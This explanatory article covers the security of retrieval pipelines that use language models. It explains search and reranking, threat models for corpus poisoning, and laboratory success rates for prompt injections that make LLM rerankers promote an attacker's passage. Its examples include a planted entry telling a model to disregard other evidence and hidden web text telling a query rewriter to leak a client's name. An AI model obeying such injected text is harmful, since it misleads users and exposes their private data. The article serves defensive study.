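# Security of retrieval pipelines that use language models at query time

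## How a retrieval pipeline works and where language models enter it

A retrieval pipeline is the part of a search tool or AI assistant that picks the few documents relevant to a question from a large collection. In an ordinary search engine, the user reads those documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model (LLM), meaning a generative model trained to follow instructions, reads them and writes a reply. The model can then answer using material that wasn't in its training data, such as a company's own files or this morning's news.

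For decades, engineers built search from word counts and database filters. Many pipelines now also call an LLM at query time, the interval between a user's question and the answer. Some use it to rephrase the question before the search, and others use it to rank the results afterwards. This creates a security problem because text written by a stranger can end up in the model's input, and the model may follow instructions in that text.

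### From question to answer

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant, "What is the hotel limit for Oslo?" The answer is in one paragraph of a travel policy, among ten thousand passages from handbooks, wiki pages and old emails.

Before a user submits a query, software indexes the files by splitting each one into passages, called chunks, and storing them in a form that is quick to search. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the usual ways of splitting files. Some systems split after a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words), often with an overlap so that a sentence on the boundary appears whole in at least one chunk. Others split at natural breaks such as headings and paragraphs. Search engineers tend to say "document" for whatever unit the index holds, whether a chunk or a whole file.

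At query time, the pipeline narrows the collection in steps, which *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes. A first lookup scores all *N* documents and passes the best *n* to a reranker, which examines them more closely and reorders them. The pipeline then keeps the top *k*, and the answering model, the LLM that writes the reply, receives only those. In the paper's product search experiments, *n* was 10 and *k* was 5. Other systems send far more documents to the reranker. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), which matched tweets to the scientific papers they referred to, sent 100.

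Both cuts limit which models an attacker's document can reach. No later model reads a document that misses the top *n*, and only the reranker reads one that lands between *k* and *n*. Much attack research gives the attacked document directly to a model without checking that the search would have found it, a setup Yin and colleagues call a frozen context.

### Lookup without a learned model

Exact match, the simplest lookup, returns documents that contain a given string or have a field equal to a given value, such as an invoice number, product code or file name. A metadata filter applies the same idea to labels attached to the documents, such as country = Norway or year = 2026. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) describes an industrial deployment that applies the filter before the search, where it limits which documents the search can return but does not change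 how they are scored.

To rank documents by their words, the standard formula is BM25. The variant in the Lucene search library, as *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) gives it with slightly different symbols, is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{t}w_i\,\frac{\text{tf}_i}{\text{tf}_i+k_1B}$$

with

$$w_i=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-\text{df}_i+0.5}{\text{df}_i+0.5}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad B=1-b+b\,\frac{L_d}{L_{\text{avg}}}$$

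Here *q* is the query, made up of the words $q_1$ to $q_t$, and *d* is the document. The weight $w_i$ is larger for rarer words. It depends on *N*, the number of documents in the collection, and $\text{df}_i$, the number of them that contain $q_i$. The term frequency $\text{tf}_i$ is the number of times $q_i$ occurs in *d*. *B* corrects for document length, where $L_d$ is the length of *d* in tokens and $L_{\text{avg}}$ is the average across the collection. The engineer sets the constants $k_1$, which controls how quickly repeated occurrences of a word add less to the score, and *b*, between 0 and 1, which controls how heavily length counts. Values of $k_1$ from 1.2 to 2 and of *b* from 0.5 to 0.8 work reasonably well on many collections.

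For example, suppose 50 of the ten thousand passages contain "Oslo" and 1,000 contain "hotel". The first factor, the inverse document frequency, is 5.29 for "Oslo" and 2.30 for "hotel", so the rare word counts for more than twice as much. With $k_1$ = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75, one "Oslo" in a passage of average length adds 2.40 to the score. Ten add 4.72, and no number of repetitions can add more than 5.29. In a passage twice the average length, a single "Oslo" adds only 1.71. The travel policy contains each word once, which adds 3.45 to its score. If it used "accommodation" instead of "hotel", the word the employee typed, its score would be 1.05 lower, because BM25 matches words without regard to their meaning.

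All of this is done by counting words, and the counts are stored in an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word and how often it appears in them. Exact match, metadata filters and BM25 together make up model-free lookup, in which no learned model runs at query time.

### Embedding lookup and cross-encoders

Embedding lookup is the usual remedy for the "accommodation" problem. A learned encoder turns each text into a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers, and training arranges the vectors so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The usual measure of "similar" is the cosine of the angle between the query vector **q** and the document vector **d**:

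$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\sum_j q_j d_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j d_j^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With only two numbers per vector, a query at (3, 4) and a document at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while the same query and a document at (4, −3) score 0. Some systems use the dot product instead, which gives the same score when all vectors have length one. A paragraph about accommodation ceilings can score highly against a question about hotel limits even if they share no words. However, Shah and colleagues point out that compressing a whole passage into one vector loses detail.

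Embedding lookup runs a model at query time. Document vectors can be computed in advance and stored in the index, but the encoder has to run on each new query. Unlike an LLM, the encoder outputs only a vector, which contains no words or commands. Learned sparse retrieval also relies on a model, although it resembles keyword search. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues, 2026) includes one such system, SPLADE, whose neural encoder adds related terms to both queries and documents.

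A cross-encoder reads the query and document together as one text, so it can compare every word of the question with every word of the passage, and it outputs a single relevance score, as *Comparative Analysis of Neural Retriever-Reranker Pipelines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes. This recovers much of what the vector lost, such as negation. But the score depends on both texts, so the system can't compute it before the query arrives, and scoring a full collection would take one pass of the network per document. Cross-encoders therefore usually serve as rerankers. In the *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* system, cosine similarity picked the nearest 100 papers and the cross-encoder scored only those.

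### Rerankers built on an LLM

An LLM reranker uses a general-purpose language model in place of a cross-encoder. The prompt contains the query, one or more retrieved documents and a request to judge them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Podolak, Janićijević and colleagues, 2025) compares the four common formats for this prompt.

In the pointwise format, the model scores one passage at a time. One version asks the model whether the passage answers the query and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Another prompts the model for a question that the passage would answer, and scores the passage by the probability the model assigns to the user's query as that question. Both versions need the model's token probabilities, so Podolak and colleagues consider the format unsuitable for closed models such as GPT-4. Like a cross-encoder, a pointwise reranker takes a pair of texts and outputs a number.

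In the pairwise format, the model reads two documents and picks the more relevant one. A hundred candidates make 4,950 possible pairs, so implementations use a sorting algorithm that skips most of them.

Setwise reranking has the model compare a small set of documents, often three or four, instead of two. The model gives only the label of the best one, and a sorting algorithm builds the ranking from these choices. Podolak and colleagues put the document with the best earlier score first and told the model to choose it when in doubt. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) show the model the entire pool of candidates. The model picks the best and the worst, and the program removes both from the pool and fills the ranking from its two ends inward. Ordering 100 passages this way takes 50 comparisons.

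In listwise reranking, a language model orders a whole list of passages at once. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) introduced a widely used version, in which the model receives numbered passages and outputs the numbers in order of relevance. If the list is too long for one prompt, the model orders it in overlapping windows, starting from the bottom. With 100 passages, a window of 20 and steps of 10, it first orders positions 81 to 100, then 71 to 90, and so on. The top half of each window is carried into the next one. A passage in last place can therefore reach first place in a single pass if it ranks in the top ten in each of the first eight windows and first in the ninth.

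Except in the pointwise format, a document's text is in front of the model while the model judges that document's competitors.

To measure how good an order is, researchers mostly use nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. Human judges first grade each document for relevance. Each grade, divided by a discount that grows with the document's position, goes into a sum:

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

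where $\text{rel}_i$ is the grade of the document in position *i* and *p* is the number of positions counted. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG, between 0 and 1. Say the Oslo search returns three documents: a general page on travel costs (grade 2), a canteen menu (grade 0) and the travel policy itself (grade 3), in that order. The sum is 2/1 + 0/1.585 + 3/2 = 3.5. The ideal order, policy, general page, menu, gives 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 0/2 = 4.26, so nDCG is 3.5/4.26 = 0.82. If somebody gets the canteen menu to the top, with the policy second and the general page third, it falls to 0.68. The figure most papers report, nDCG@10, applies the same arithmetic to the first ten results. Some replace the grade with $2^{\text{rel}}-1$, which gives the top grades more weight, so scores from different papers are not always on one scale.

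nDCG is a poor alarm for some attacks. If a seller pushes her product past a rival with the same relevance grade, she has what she wanted and nDCG does not move at all. Attack studies therefore also report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. The goal differs from study to study.

### Query rewriting

LLMs are also used on the question itself, before the search. The most familiar case is a follow-up question. Our employee asks, "And for Bergen?", which gives a keyword search little besides a city name. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a component that rewrites such a fragment as a standalone question ("What is the hotel limit for Bergen?") by filling in whatever it refers to from earlier user and assistant turns. The prompt in *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, instructs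 the model to leave a clear question unchanged and to add no concepts that are absent from the conversation.

Other rewriters add text to a question that is already complete. Bigdeli and colleagues compared ten such methods. GenQR, one of the simplest, prompts an LLM for useful keywords and appends them to the query. For the Oslo query, these might be "lodging", "accommodation" and "per diem". Query2Doc prompts the LLM to write a passage that reads like an answer, then appends the passage.

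*Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduces HyDE, a method that searches with an answer invented by the LLM. The LLM writes something like "Employees may spend up to 2,000 kroner a night in Oslo", an encoder turns the sentence into a vector, and the search returns the real documents nearest to it. The 2,000 may well be wrong, but Gao and colleagues accept this because they argue that the encoder's compression filters out false details while keeping the general shape of a correct answer.

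In another group of methods, which Bigdeli and colleagues call corpus-grounded, the LLM reads documents before it rewrites the query. LameR runs the original query, shows the first ten results to the model and collects five rewrites. CSQE has an LLM pick relevant sentences from the first ten results and adds them to the query. Anyone who wrote one of those ten documents can therefore influence the rewriting step, which is not possible with GenQR.

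Some questions, such as "Is the hotel limit higher in Oslo than in Stockholm?", are easier to answer with more than one search. The method in *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) has an LLM write sub-questions, searches for each of them and for the original question, and merges the results. The sub-question searches return some passages that have little to do with the original question, so a reranker scores all the passages against that question, and the method keeps the top *k*.

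An LLM can also write a filter that limits which documents are searched. In *Multi-Meta-RAG* (2024), a helper model reads a question about the news and writes a filter on the source and publication date, guided by a few examples in its prompt. It sometimes used a "not in" condition correctly even though none of the examples contained one. About 23% of the questions involved time, but only about 16% got a date filter. The system in *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems* (2026) turns a request into conditions such as protein above 12 grams, then runs an embedding search among the foods that remain. If the model writes an invalid filter, the system tries a looser one based on food group, and if that also fails, it searches without a filter. A wrong filter condition can do more harm than a wrong extra keyword because it can exclude the right document altogether.

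The furthest step in this direction is to have the LLM write a complete database command. This is called text-to-SQL, after the standard database language, and *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) surveys it. If the company kept its hotel limits in a table, the LLM would write the command that looks up the row for Oslo.

### From exact match to repeated search

The table orders these designs roughly by how much outside text reaches a learned model at query time and how much the model's output can vary, with both increasing toward the bottom.

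| Design | Model at query time | What the model reads | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, metadata filter | none | – | – |
| BM25 | none | – | – |
| Embedding lookup | encoder | the query | a vector |
| Cross-encoder | small scoring model | the query and one document | a score |
| Query rewriting | LLM | the query, sometimes the conversation or first results | a new query, filter or command |
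| LLM reranker | LLM | the query and one or more documents | a judgement or an order |
| Repeated search | LLM | the query and the results so far | the next query, or a decision to stop |

The two designs that use an LLM only once could be ranked in either order. A rewriter that receives only the user's question takes in less outside text than any reranker, but it can output anything, whereas a setwise reranker should output only a label.

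Real systems also mix the levels. In *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, an LLM proposes search terms, and software can check the inverted index to see how many documents in the collection contain each one. The terms then join the original query in a single weighted BM25 search. That lookup uses no model, although the pipeline around it does. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes ThinkQE, which revises its query expansion after each search based on the results, so the retrieved text can influence the next query in every round.

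"Model-free" describes one stage of a pipeline. An assistant that finds documents only by exact match still passes them to an LLM, which writes the answer.

### Prompt injection and the people who attempt it

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction even though it comes from someone with no authority to give one. It is possible because an LLM receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two forms aimed at rerankers. One tells the model to name the attacker's document as the most relevant, and the other redefines "relevant" so that the attacker's document fits.

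Corpus poisoning is the practice of adding or editing documents so that a search returns what the attacker wants. A poisoned document may contain an instruction, a false statement, or text that raises its relevance score, such as repeated query words. The last technique, called relevance manipulation, requires no instruction and can work on systems that have no LLM.

An attacker's options depend on where their text enters the pipeline. The first kind of attacker can edit a document. Examples are a seller who writes her own product listing, a contributor to the company wiki, and anyone whose email the assistant indexes. *Can It Reach the Generator?* formally defines this attacker as one who adds text to one existing document and changes nothing else in the collection. Such an attacker often does not know what users will ask. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang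 and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks prepared for particular, known queries from attacks meant to work across queries not yet asked.

Other attackers act through the query, either as users trying to extract records they have no right to see or as outsiders whose wording ends up in someone else's question. One method that Xu and colleagues list, GGPP, adds specially chosen tokens to a query so that the search returns false documents.

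The remaining attacker has text in the conversation or in the assistant's memory, a store of notes and past exchanges that some assistants search in later sessions. The text might come from a web page that the assistant summarised earlier. A rewriter that uses earlier turns to complete a question such as "And for Bergen?" will also read the attacker's text. Xu and colleagues cite AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA as attacks that plant records in an agent's memory to steer its later searches, plans or actions.

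Far more is known about hostile documents than about hostile queries or planted memories. Xu and colleagues sorted 64 attack papers by the first point at which the attacker acts. In 42 of them, the attacker plants material before any search. These include the memory attacks, but most involve poisoned documents. Only 5 papers tamper with the query, the ranking or the retrieval model, while 16 try to extract private content. The survey undercounts what people who write queries can do, because it excludes attacks that stay within the user's prompt and never touch outside knowledge, but this does not explain the whole imbalance.

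## What the design of each stage allows a hostile text to do

Much of what an attacker can do to a retrieval pipeline follows from its design, so one can work it out without running experiments. For each stage, it helps to ask whose text it reads, what it can output, and whether one document's text can change another's rank. A cross-encoder, for example, can misjudge relevance, but it can't leak a salary figure because it outputs only a relevance score.

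If a stage runs an LLM, the harm a hostile text can do also depends heavily on whether the model can process a document without ever following instructions in it.

### Can a model separate instructions from data?

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that LLMs may never have an equivalent fix. An LLM only predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as data.

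He calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has privileges and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he thinks that with LLMs they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. He thinks marking which parts of a prompt are data makes attacks harder. Blocking known hostile phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can reword them endlessly.

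Other official bodies broadly agree. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, called indirect prompt injection an "intrinsic vulnerability" in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023). In a later guide, the BSI offers filters and safer prompt designs but concedes that there is "no single bullet proof solution", according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend a clear hierarchy of instructions in the prompt and say that controls on inputs can "partially mitigate" common risks. They also recommend retrieval as a remedy for invented answers, although it puts more outside text into the prompt, which they warn about elsewhere in the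 document.

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove that no amount of training can fully solve the problem in models of the current kind. Their proof concerns decisions such as refusing a request, calling a tool or writing to memory. They define a model as secure if it makes the same decision for any two untrusted texts with the same meaning, however an attacker encodes or pads them.

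The proof first asks how well anything could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the model's internal representations. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e^{*}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\text{TV})$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are distributed identically, so a TV of 0.9 leaves an error rate of 5%. The raw word vectors overlap, because "the" has the same vector in an instruction as in a document. Pant and colleagues found that, with three models' vocabularies, 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in users' messages. The next step in the proof is that a model trains on finitely many versions of a text, but an attacker can produce endless others, so good behaviour on the training versions doesn't guarantee good behaviour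 on the rest.

This rules out a guarantee but does not show that attacks succeed. The argument from finite training would apply to almost any learned classifier. For the deeper layers, where the model can also use position and context, Pant and colleagues have to assume that the two kinds of text overlap. They support this assumption with measurements at five layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The two kinds of text were furthest apart at layer 8 and drew closer again toward the output, but did not separate fully at any measured layer. When they tried five injection techniques on this model and a Mistral model, both models refused every time, and only the length and wording of the replies changed.

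The theorem doesn't apply to systems that enforce a separation by construction, such as a model that processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, or a system in which a program outside the model decides whether a tool may run. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model itself by applying a fixed rotation to the vector of every token that counts as data, so the same word has one vector in an instruction and another in a document. In two dimensions, a quarter turn would change (3, 4) into (−4, 3), which has the same length but a different direction. This suits retrieval well because the pipeline's own software inserts the documents and can track where each one starts and ends. If an attacker writes a fake end-of-document marker, the software rotates that too.

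ASIDE's rotation gives the model a label that an attacker can't forge, but the labelled text still goes through the same computation, and the model still has to learn to act on the label. Pant and colleagues' claim that ASIDE provides exactly the separation their result requires therefore seems too generous. They point out elsewhere in the paper that even perfect knowledge of which positions are untrusted would not stop the text in those positions from influencing the output.

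None of these sources claims that today's models reliably separate instructions from data. A cautious designer therefore assumes that any LLM that reads a hostile document might obey it, and limits what can happen if it does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) takes this approach with agents, using the structure of the system to resist injection.

### When one document can change another's score

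In embedding lookup, a document's score depends only on its own vector and the query's. A seller can edit her page to bring its vector closer to a query's, and any rival she overtakes will drop one place, but she can't lower the rival's score. To push the best document out of the top ten, she would need ten documents that outscore it. The same limits apply to a cross-encoder and to an LLM reranker that scores one document per prompt.

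An attacker can weakly influence how BM25 scores other documents by changing the statistics that all documents share. In the earlier example, 50 of 10,000 passages contained "Oslo", which gave the word a weight of 5.29. Adding one more passage with "Oslo" lowers the weight to 5.27. Adding a thousand would lower it to 2.35, just below the weight of "hotel", and a page that mainly discusses hotels might then overtake one that mainly discusses Oslo. The average document length would also shift a little. But these changes affect the whole collection, so they are poorly suited to attacking one rival, and an attacker who can edit only one document barely changes the shared statistics.

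Pairwise, setwise and listwise rerankers are different because they put rival documents in one prompt. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, studied a related design, in which an LLM reads several documents together but gives each its own score. They split the scores into two parts:

$$f_B(x,\pi)=\mu_B(x)+\delta_B(x,\pi)$$

Here *x* is the query together with its candidate documents, *B* is the number of documents per prompt, and π is the order in which they appear. μ is the average over all orders, and δ is the amount a particular order adds to or subtracts from that average. When *B* = 1, δ is zero and μ can't depend on neighbouring documents. With more than one document in the prompt, a document's score can depend on everything else in it.

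Even without an attack, the order of the passages can greatly change which ones a model selects. Frohmann and colleagues took the top 100 passages for each query, had a small Qwen model score them in five prompts of 20, and repeated this with the passages in ten random orders. Each time, they kept the passages that scored above a fixed cutoff. Two of the resulting sets shared, on average, 44% of their combined passages. Training the model to give consistent scores raised this overlap to 84%. Across five trained versions, the overlap ranged from 66% to 84%, but nDCG@10, the usual quality measure, differed by at most 0.010 and so would not have revealed the difference in consistency.

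Shuffling changed both a passage's position and its neighbours in that experiment. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*. For each query, they took one relevant document and had an LLM judge it 30 times as part of a small batch. They first kept the batch identical, then shuffled its order, and finally replaced the other documents as well. With ten documents in the batch, the variance of the judgements rose from 0.062 to 0.103 and then to 0.113. Order accounted for about 36% of the final variance, the choice of neighbours for about 9%, and randomness in the model's output for the remaining 55%. Huang and colleagues caution that these shares are a rough guide because the causes are not fully independent.

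Nine percent is small, but those neighbours were ordinary documents that happened to share a batch. A hostile neighbour can contain instructions for judging the whole batch. Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, attribute the success of such attacks to "boundary confusion", in which the model fails to separate a document's content from instructions planted in it, and "priority confusion", in which it drops the original ranking criteria when given conflicting ones. An instruction that redefines relevance can therefore raise the attacker's document and lower its rivals in the same step.

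An attacker also has some indirect control over the order of documents. If the pipeline splits a ranked list into prompts of 20 documents, a document that rises from position 30 to position 15 pushes the one at position 20 into the next prompt, where it appears alongside different documents.

Averaging scores over several random orders, the standard remedy for sensitivity to order, would give partial protection. If 100 documents are split into five prompts of 20, a given rival shares a prompt with the hostile document in about 19% of shuffles, so the hostile text can't affect most of that rival's scores. But it can affect the hostile document's own score in every shuffle.

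A pointwise reranker scores one document per prompt, so a hostile document cannot affect other documents' scores, but it can still contain text requesting a high score. There is little laboratory evidence on this, partly because the attacks that Qian and colleagues designed target comparisons between documents. Yin and colleagues left pointwise rerankers out of their study for that reason.

### What a reranker or a rewriter can output

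A reranker's output is easy to check. If the pipeline sends ten numbered documents, software can confirm that the reply contains each number exactly once, and fall back on the original order if it doesn't. In the scoring method that Frohmann and colleagues use, the model writes no text. The software adds a ready-made answer form to the prompt, with a slot for each document, and reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 in each slot. If these are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the expected grade is 2.0, which becomes a score of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hostile text can still shift the probabilities, but it can't make the output omit a document or list one twice.

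With such checks in place, an attacker can make the reranker return a wrong order or fail. Ten documents have 3,628,800 possible orders, so an order carries less than three bytes of information, which is too little to hold a customer's name.

Some rerankers write free text before they answer. The model that Huang and colleagues trained, for example, writes out its reasoning and then lists the relevant passages. That text is harmless if the software discards it, but may be harmful if another model reads it.

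A wrong ranking can still do serious damage because it determines what the answering model reads. Frohmann and colleagues had an answering model respond to questions using the five highest-scoring passages. Changing the order in which the untrained scorer received the same passages changed the answering model's response in 22% of comparisons. An attacker who gets a document past the final cut has a second chance to inject instructions, this time into the answering model.

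The output of a query rewriter is much harder to constrain, since a useful search query can contain almost any words. Suppose an employee has discussed a client's unannounced merger with her assistant, which has also summarised a web page for her. Hidden text on that page contains an instruction to include the names of all companies in the conversation in later searches. When she next asks for a restaurant near the office, the rewriter uses the conversation to find the office's location and may add the client's name to the query. This does little harm if the search runs on the company's own server, but an outside search engine would receive the client's name.

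Whoever runs that engine now has the name, but the attacker benefits only if he can see the queries, for example by running the search tool himself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers publish malicious tools under names identical or similar to those of legitimate ones, and that a compromised agent can use tools to send data out unnoticed.

A rewriter that writes filters or database commands can do harm inside the company too. Some pipelines use metadata filters to enforce permissions, for example by limiting a search to files that the user's department may read. If an LLM writes the whole filter, an injected instruction could make it leave that condition out. David C judges the danger by imagining that the attacker has direct access to whatever tools the model can call. By that measure, a rewriter that can change a database puts every record in it at risk,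 while one that can only read a public catalogue poses very little risk.

In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) would let the model propose a database query but have a validator and a policy engine decide whether to run it. Ordinary software could also add the permission condition after the model has written the query, so injected text can't remove it. These checks can't determine whether a permitted query is the one the user wanted. For example, if an attacker changes a filter's year from 2026 to 2019, the query is still valid, and an employee looking for the travel policy receives an outdated one with no error message.

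### What lookup without a model prevents

Exact match, metadata filters and BM25 can't follow an instruction in a document, because they only compare and count words. This rules out prompt injection in an ordinary search engine, where people read the results themselves, but an assistant is still exposed because its answering model reads the results.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* gives the example of an application that answers questions about people's favourite books, using embedding lookup on a list that users can add to through a web form. An attacker submits an entry that begins like a typical question about books, which helps the search find it. The entry then tells the model to disregard all other evidence and states that everyone's favourite is *The Divine Comedy*. When someone asks what Sonia Young enjoys, the search returns both her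 real entry, *Sherlock Holmes*, and the planted one, and the model answers *The Divine Comedy*. The lookup worked as intended, and the injection affected only the answering model.

Exact match would have made this attack harder. The planted entry doesn't contain Sonia Young's name, so a search for that name would have missed it. The attacker would have had to include the name of each person whose answer he wanted to change. For a lookup by invoice number, he would have to know or guess the number. A filter protects even better if it uses a label the attacker can't set. Restricting a search to HR documents keeps out a hostile web page if the company's own software assigns the department label, but not if the label comes from the document itself.

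BM25 puts a different small obstacle in the attacker's way. An injected instruction makes a document longer, which lowers its score. Take a document of 100 words, the average length in its collection, that contains a query word twice. With $k_1$ = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75, the length correction *B* is 1 and the term-frequency part of the score is

$$\frac{2}{2+1.2\times1}=0.625$$

If the attacker adds a 60-word instruction that contains no query words, *B* rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.45, and the same part becomes

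$$\frac{2}{2+1.2\times1.45}=0.535$$

Many versions of BM25 also multiply this part by $k_1$ + 1, here 2.2, so it falls from 1.375 to about 1.176. With or without this factor, the document loses 14% of what the word contributed to its score, which may drop it below the cutoff when other documents have similar scores.

The protection is easy to defeat if the attacker can guess the query word. Including that word once in the 60 added words brings the figure to 3/(3 + 1.74) = 0.633, slightly higher than before the attack. Dilution also matters less in long documents. If the document and the average document were both 1,000 words long, adding 60 words without the query word would lower the figure by less than 2%. Splitting documents into chunks can help the defender more, because the instruction may end up in a chunk with no query words, which BM25 scores at zero.

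Removing the LLM from the search stages still helps, because a hostile document can no longer use an instruction to get a reranker to select it for the answering model. It has to be selected on its words or its vector alone. But defences in the search stages and at the answering model don't replace each other. Xu and colleagues note that detecting injected instructions once they reach the answering model doesn't prevent corpus poisoning or manipulated retrieval. Searching without an LLM also doesn't make the answering model less likely to follow injected instructions. Neither defence stops a document that contains no instruction but gives the wrong hotel limit.

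The table sets out the worst result at each stage, assuming that software checks the reranker's output and that nothing checks the rewriter's.

| Stage | Untrusted input | Possible output | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, metadata filter | document text and labels | documents that match | returns a hostile document that contains the right string or label |
| BM25 | document text, and weakly the whole collection | scores | ranks a document stuffed with query words near the top |
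| Embedding lookup | document text | scores | ranks a document written to lie close to the query near the top |
| Cross-encoder | one document at a time | a score | overrates the hostile document |
| LLM reranker, one document per prompt | one document at a time | a score | obeys a request for a high score |
| LLM reranker, several documents per prompt | rival documents together | an order or a choice | promotes the hostile document and demotes its rivals, or fails |
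| Query rewriting from the question alone | the question, if an outsider supplied any of its wording | a query, filter or command | runs a search or command that the user did not intend |
| Query rewriting from the conversation or documents | earlier turns, web pages, first results | a query, filter or command | sends private data to an outside search engine, or removes a permission filter |
| Answering model | every document that the search returns | free text, and tool calls if it has tools | gives a false answer, leaks data or takes an action for the attacker |

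## Laboratory attacks on language-model rerankers

A reranker's design limits what an injected instruction can achieve, but only experiments can show how often a model follows one. Qian and colleagues published a large set of such experiments on eight models in 2025. Yin and colleagues repeated them on the same models in 2026 and added new tests.

### Two injections and how often they work

Qian and colleagues' two injections both put a marker, an unusual string of characters, in the attacker's document and follow it with instructions. One tells the model to stop judging relevance and report which passage contains the marker. The other tells it to keep judging relevance but to count the passage with the marker as the most relevant, whatever it is about.

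To replace the task, an attacker must know what form of answer the software expects, such as a single letter, because the injected instruction has to ask for that form. Redefining relevance works with any ranking format that compares documents, and Qian and colleagues consider it the more practical threat. Neither injection requires the model's weights or any practice runs.

The trials used search queries from the TREC Deep Learning collections of 2019 and 2020, for which human judges had graded passages by relevance. Each combination of model, ranking format and injection got up to 4,096 trials. The model received two passages with different grades in a pairwise trial, and four passages in a setwise or listwise trial. It first ranked the clean passages. The researchers then added the injection to a passage it had not chosen and repeated the comparison. An attack succeeded if the model now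 chose that passage or, in the listwise format, put it first. Replies in an unusable format did not count toward the success rate.

The table gives success rates in per cent for the 2019 queries, with the injection at the end of the passage. The first number in each cell is Qian and colleagues' result and the second is the replication's.

| Model | Injection | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
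| GPT-4.1-mini | replaces the task | 98 / 99 | 98 / 98 | 59 / 40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | redefines relevance | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | replaces the task | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 79 / 55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | redefines relevance | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | replaces the task | 91 / 96 | 72 / 87 | 20 / 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | redefines relevance | 27 / 8 | 62 / 84 | 29 / 38 |

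Redefining relevance succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B in practically every trial. Replacing the task worked less well in the listwise format, but those figures are the least reliable in the table. The original injection for that format contained an error that led to many unusable replies. Yin and colleagues corrected it after consulting Qian's team, so the two numbers in each cell come from different injection texts. Even with the corrected text, Llama-3.3-70B produced a valid ranking in only 2,919 of 4,096 trials. The attack's 55% success rate against that model excludes the invalid replies, and counting them as failures would lower it to 39%.

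Qwen3-8B's results varied with both the injection and the trial format. In the replication, it obeyed the task replacement in 96% of pairwise trials and the redefinition in only 8%, yet the same redefinition worked in 84% of setwise trials. Neither paper explains the difference. An engineer who tested this model with only one injection in one format could easily conclude that it was safe. Its setwise rates also rose by 16 and 22 points between the original study and the replication, which Yin and colleagues attribute to small differences in the software environment. For smaller models, rates can differ by about 20 points between laboratories.

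### Model size, position and document length

Qian and colleagues concluded that more capable models are easier to hijack, and the replication mostly supports this. Among Google's Gemma-3 models, attacks that replaced the task succeeded in 16% of pairwise trials with 1 billion parameters, 61% with 4 billion, 96% with 12 billion and 99% with 27 billion, possibly because larger models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

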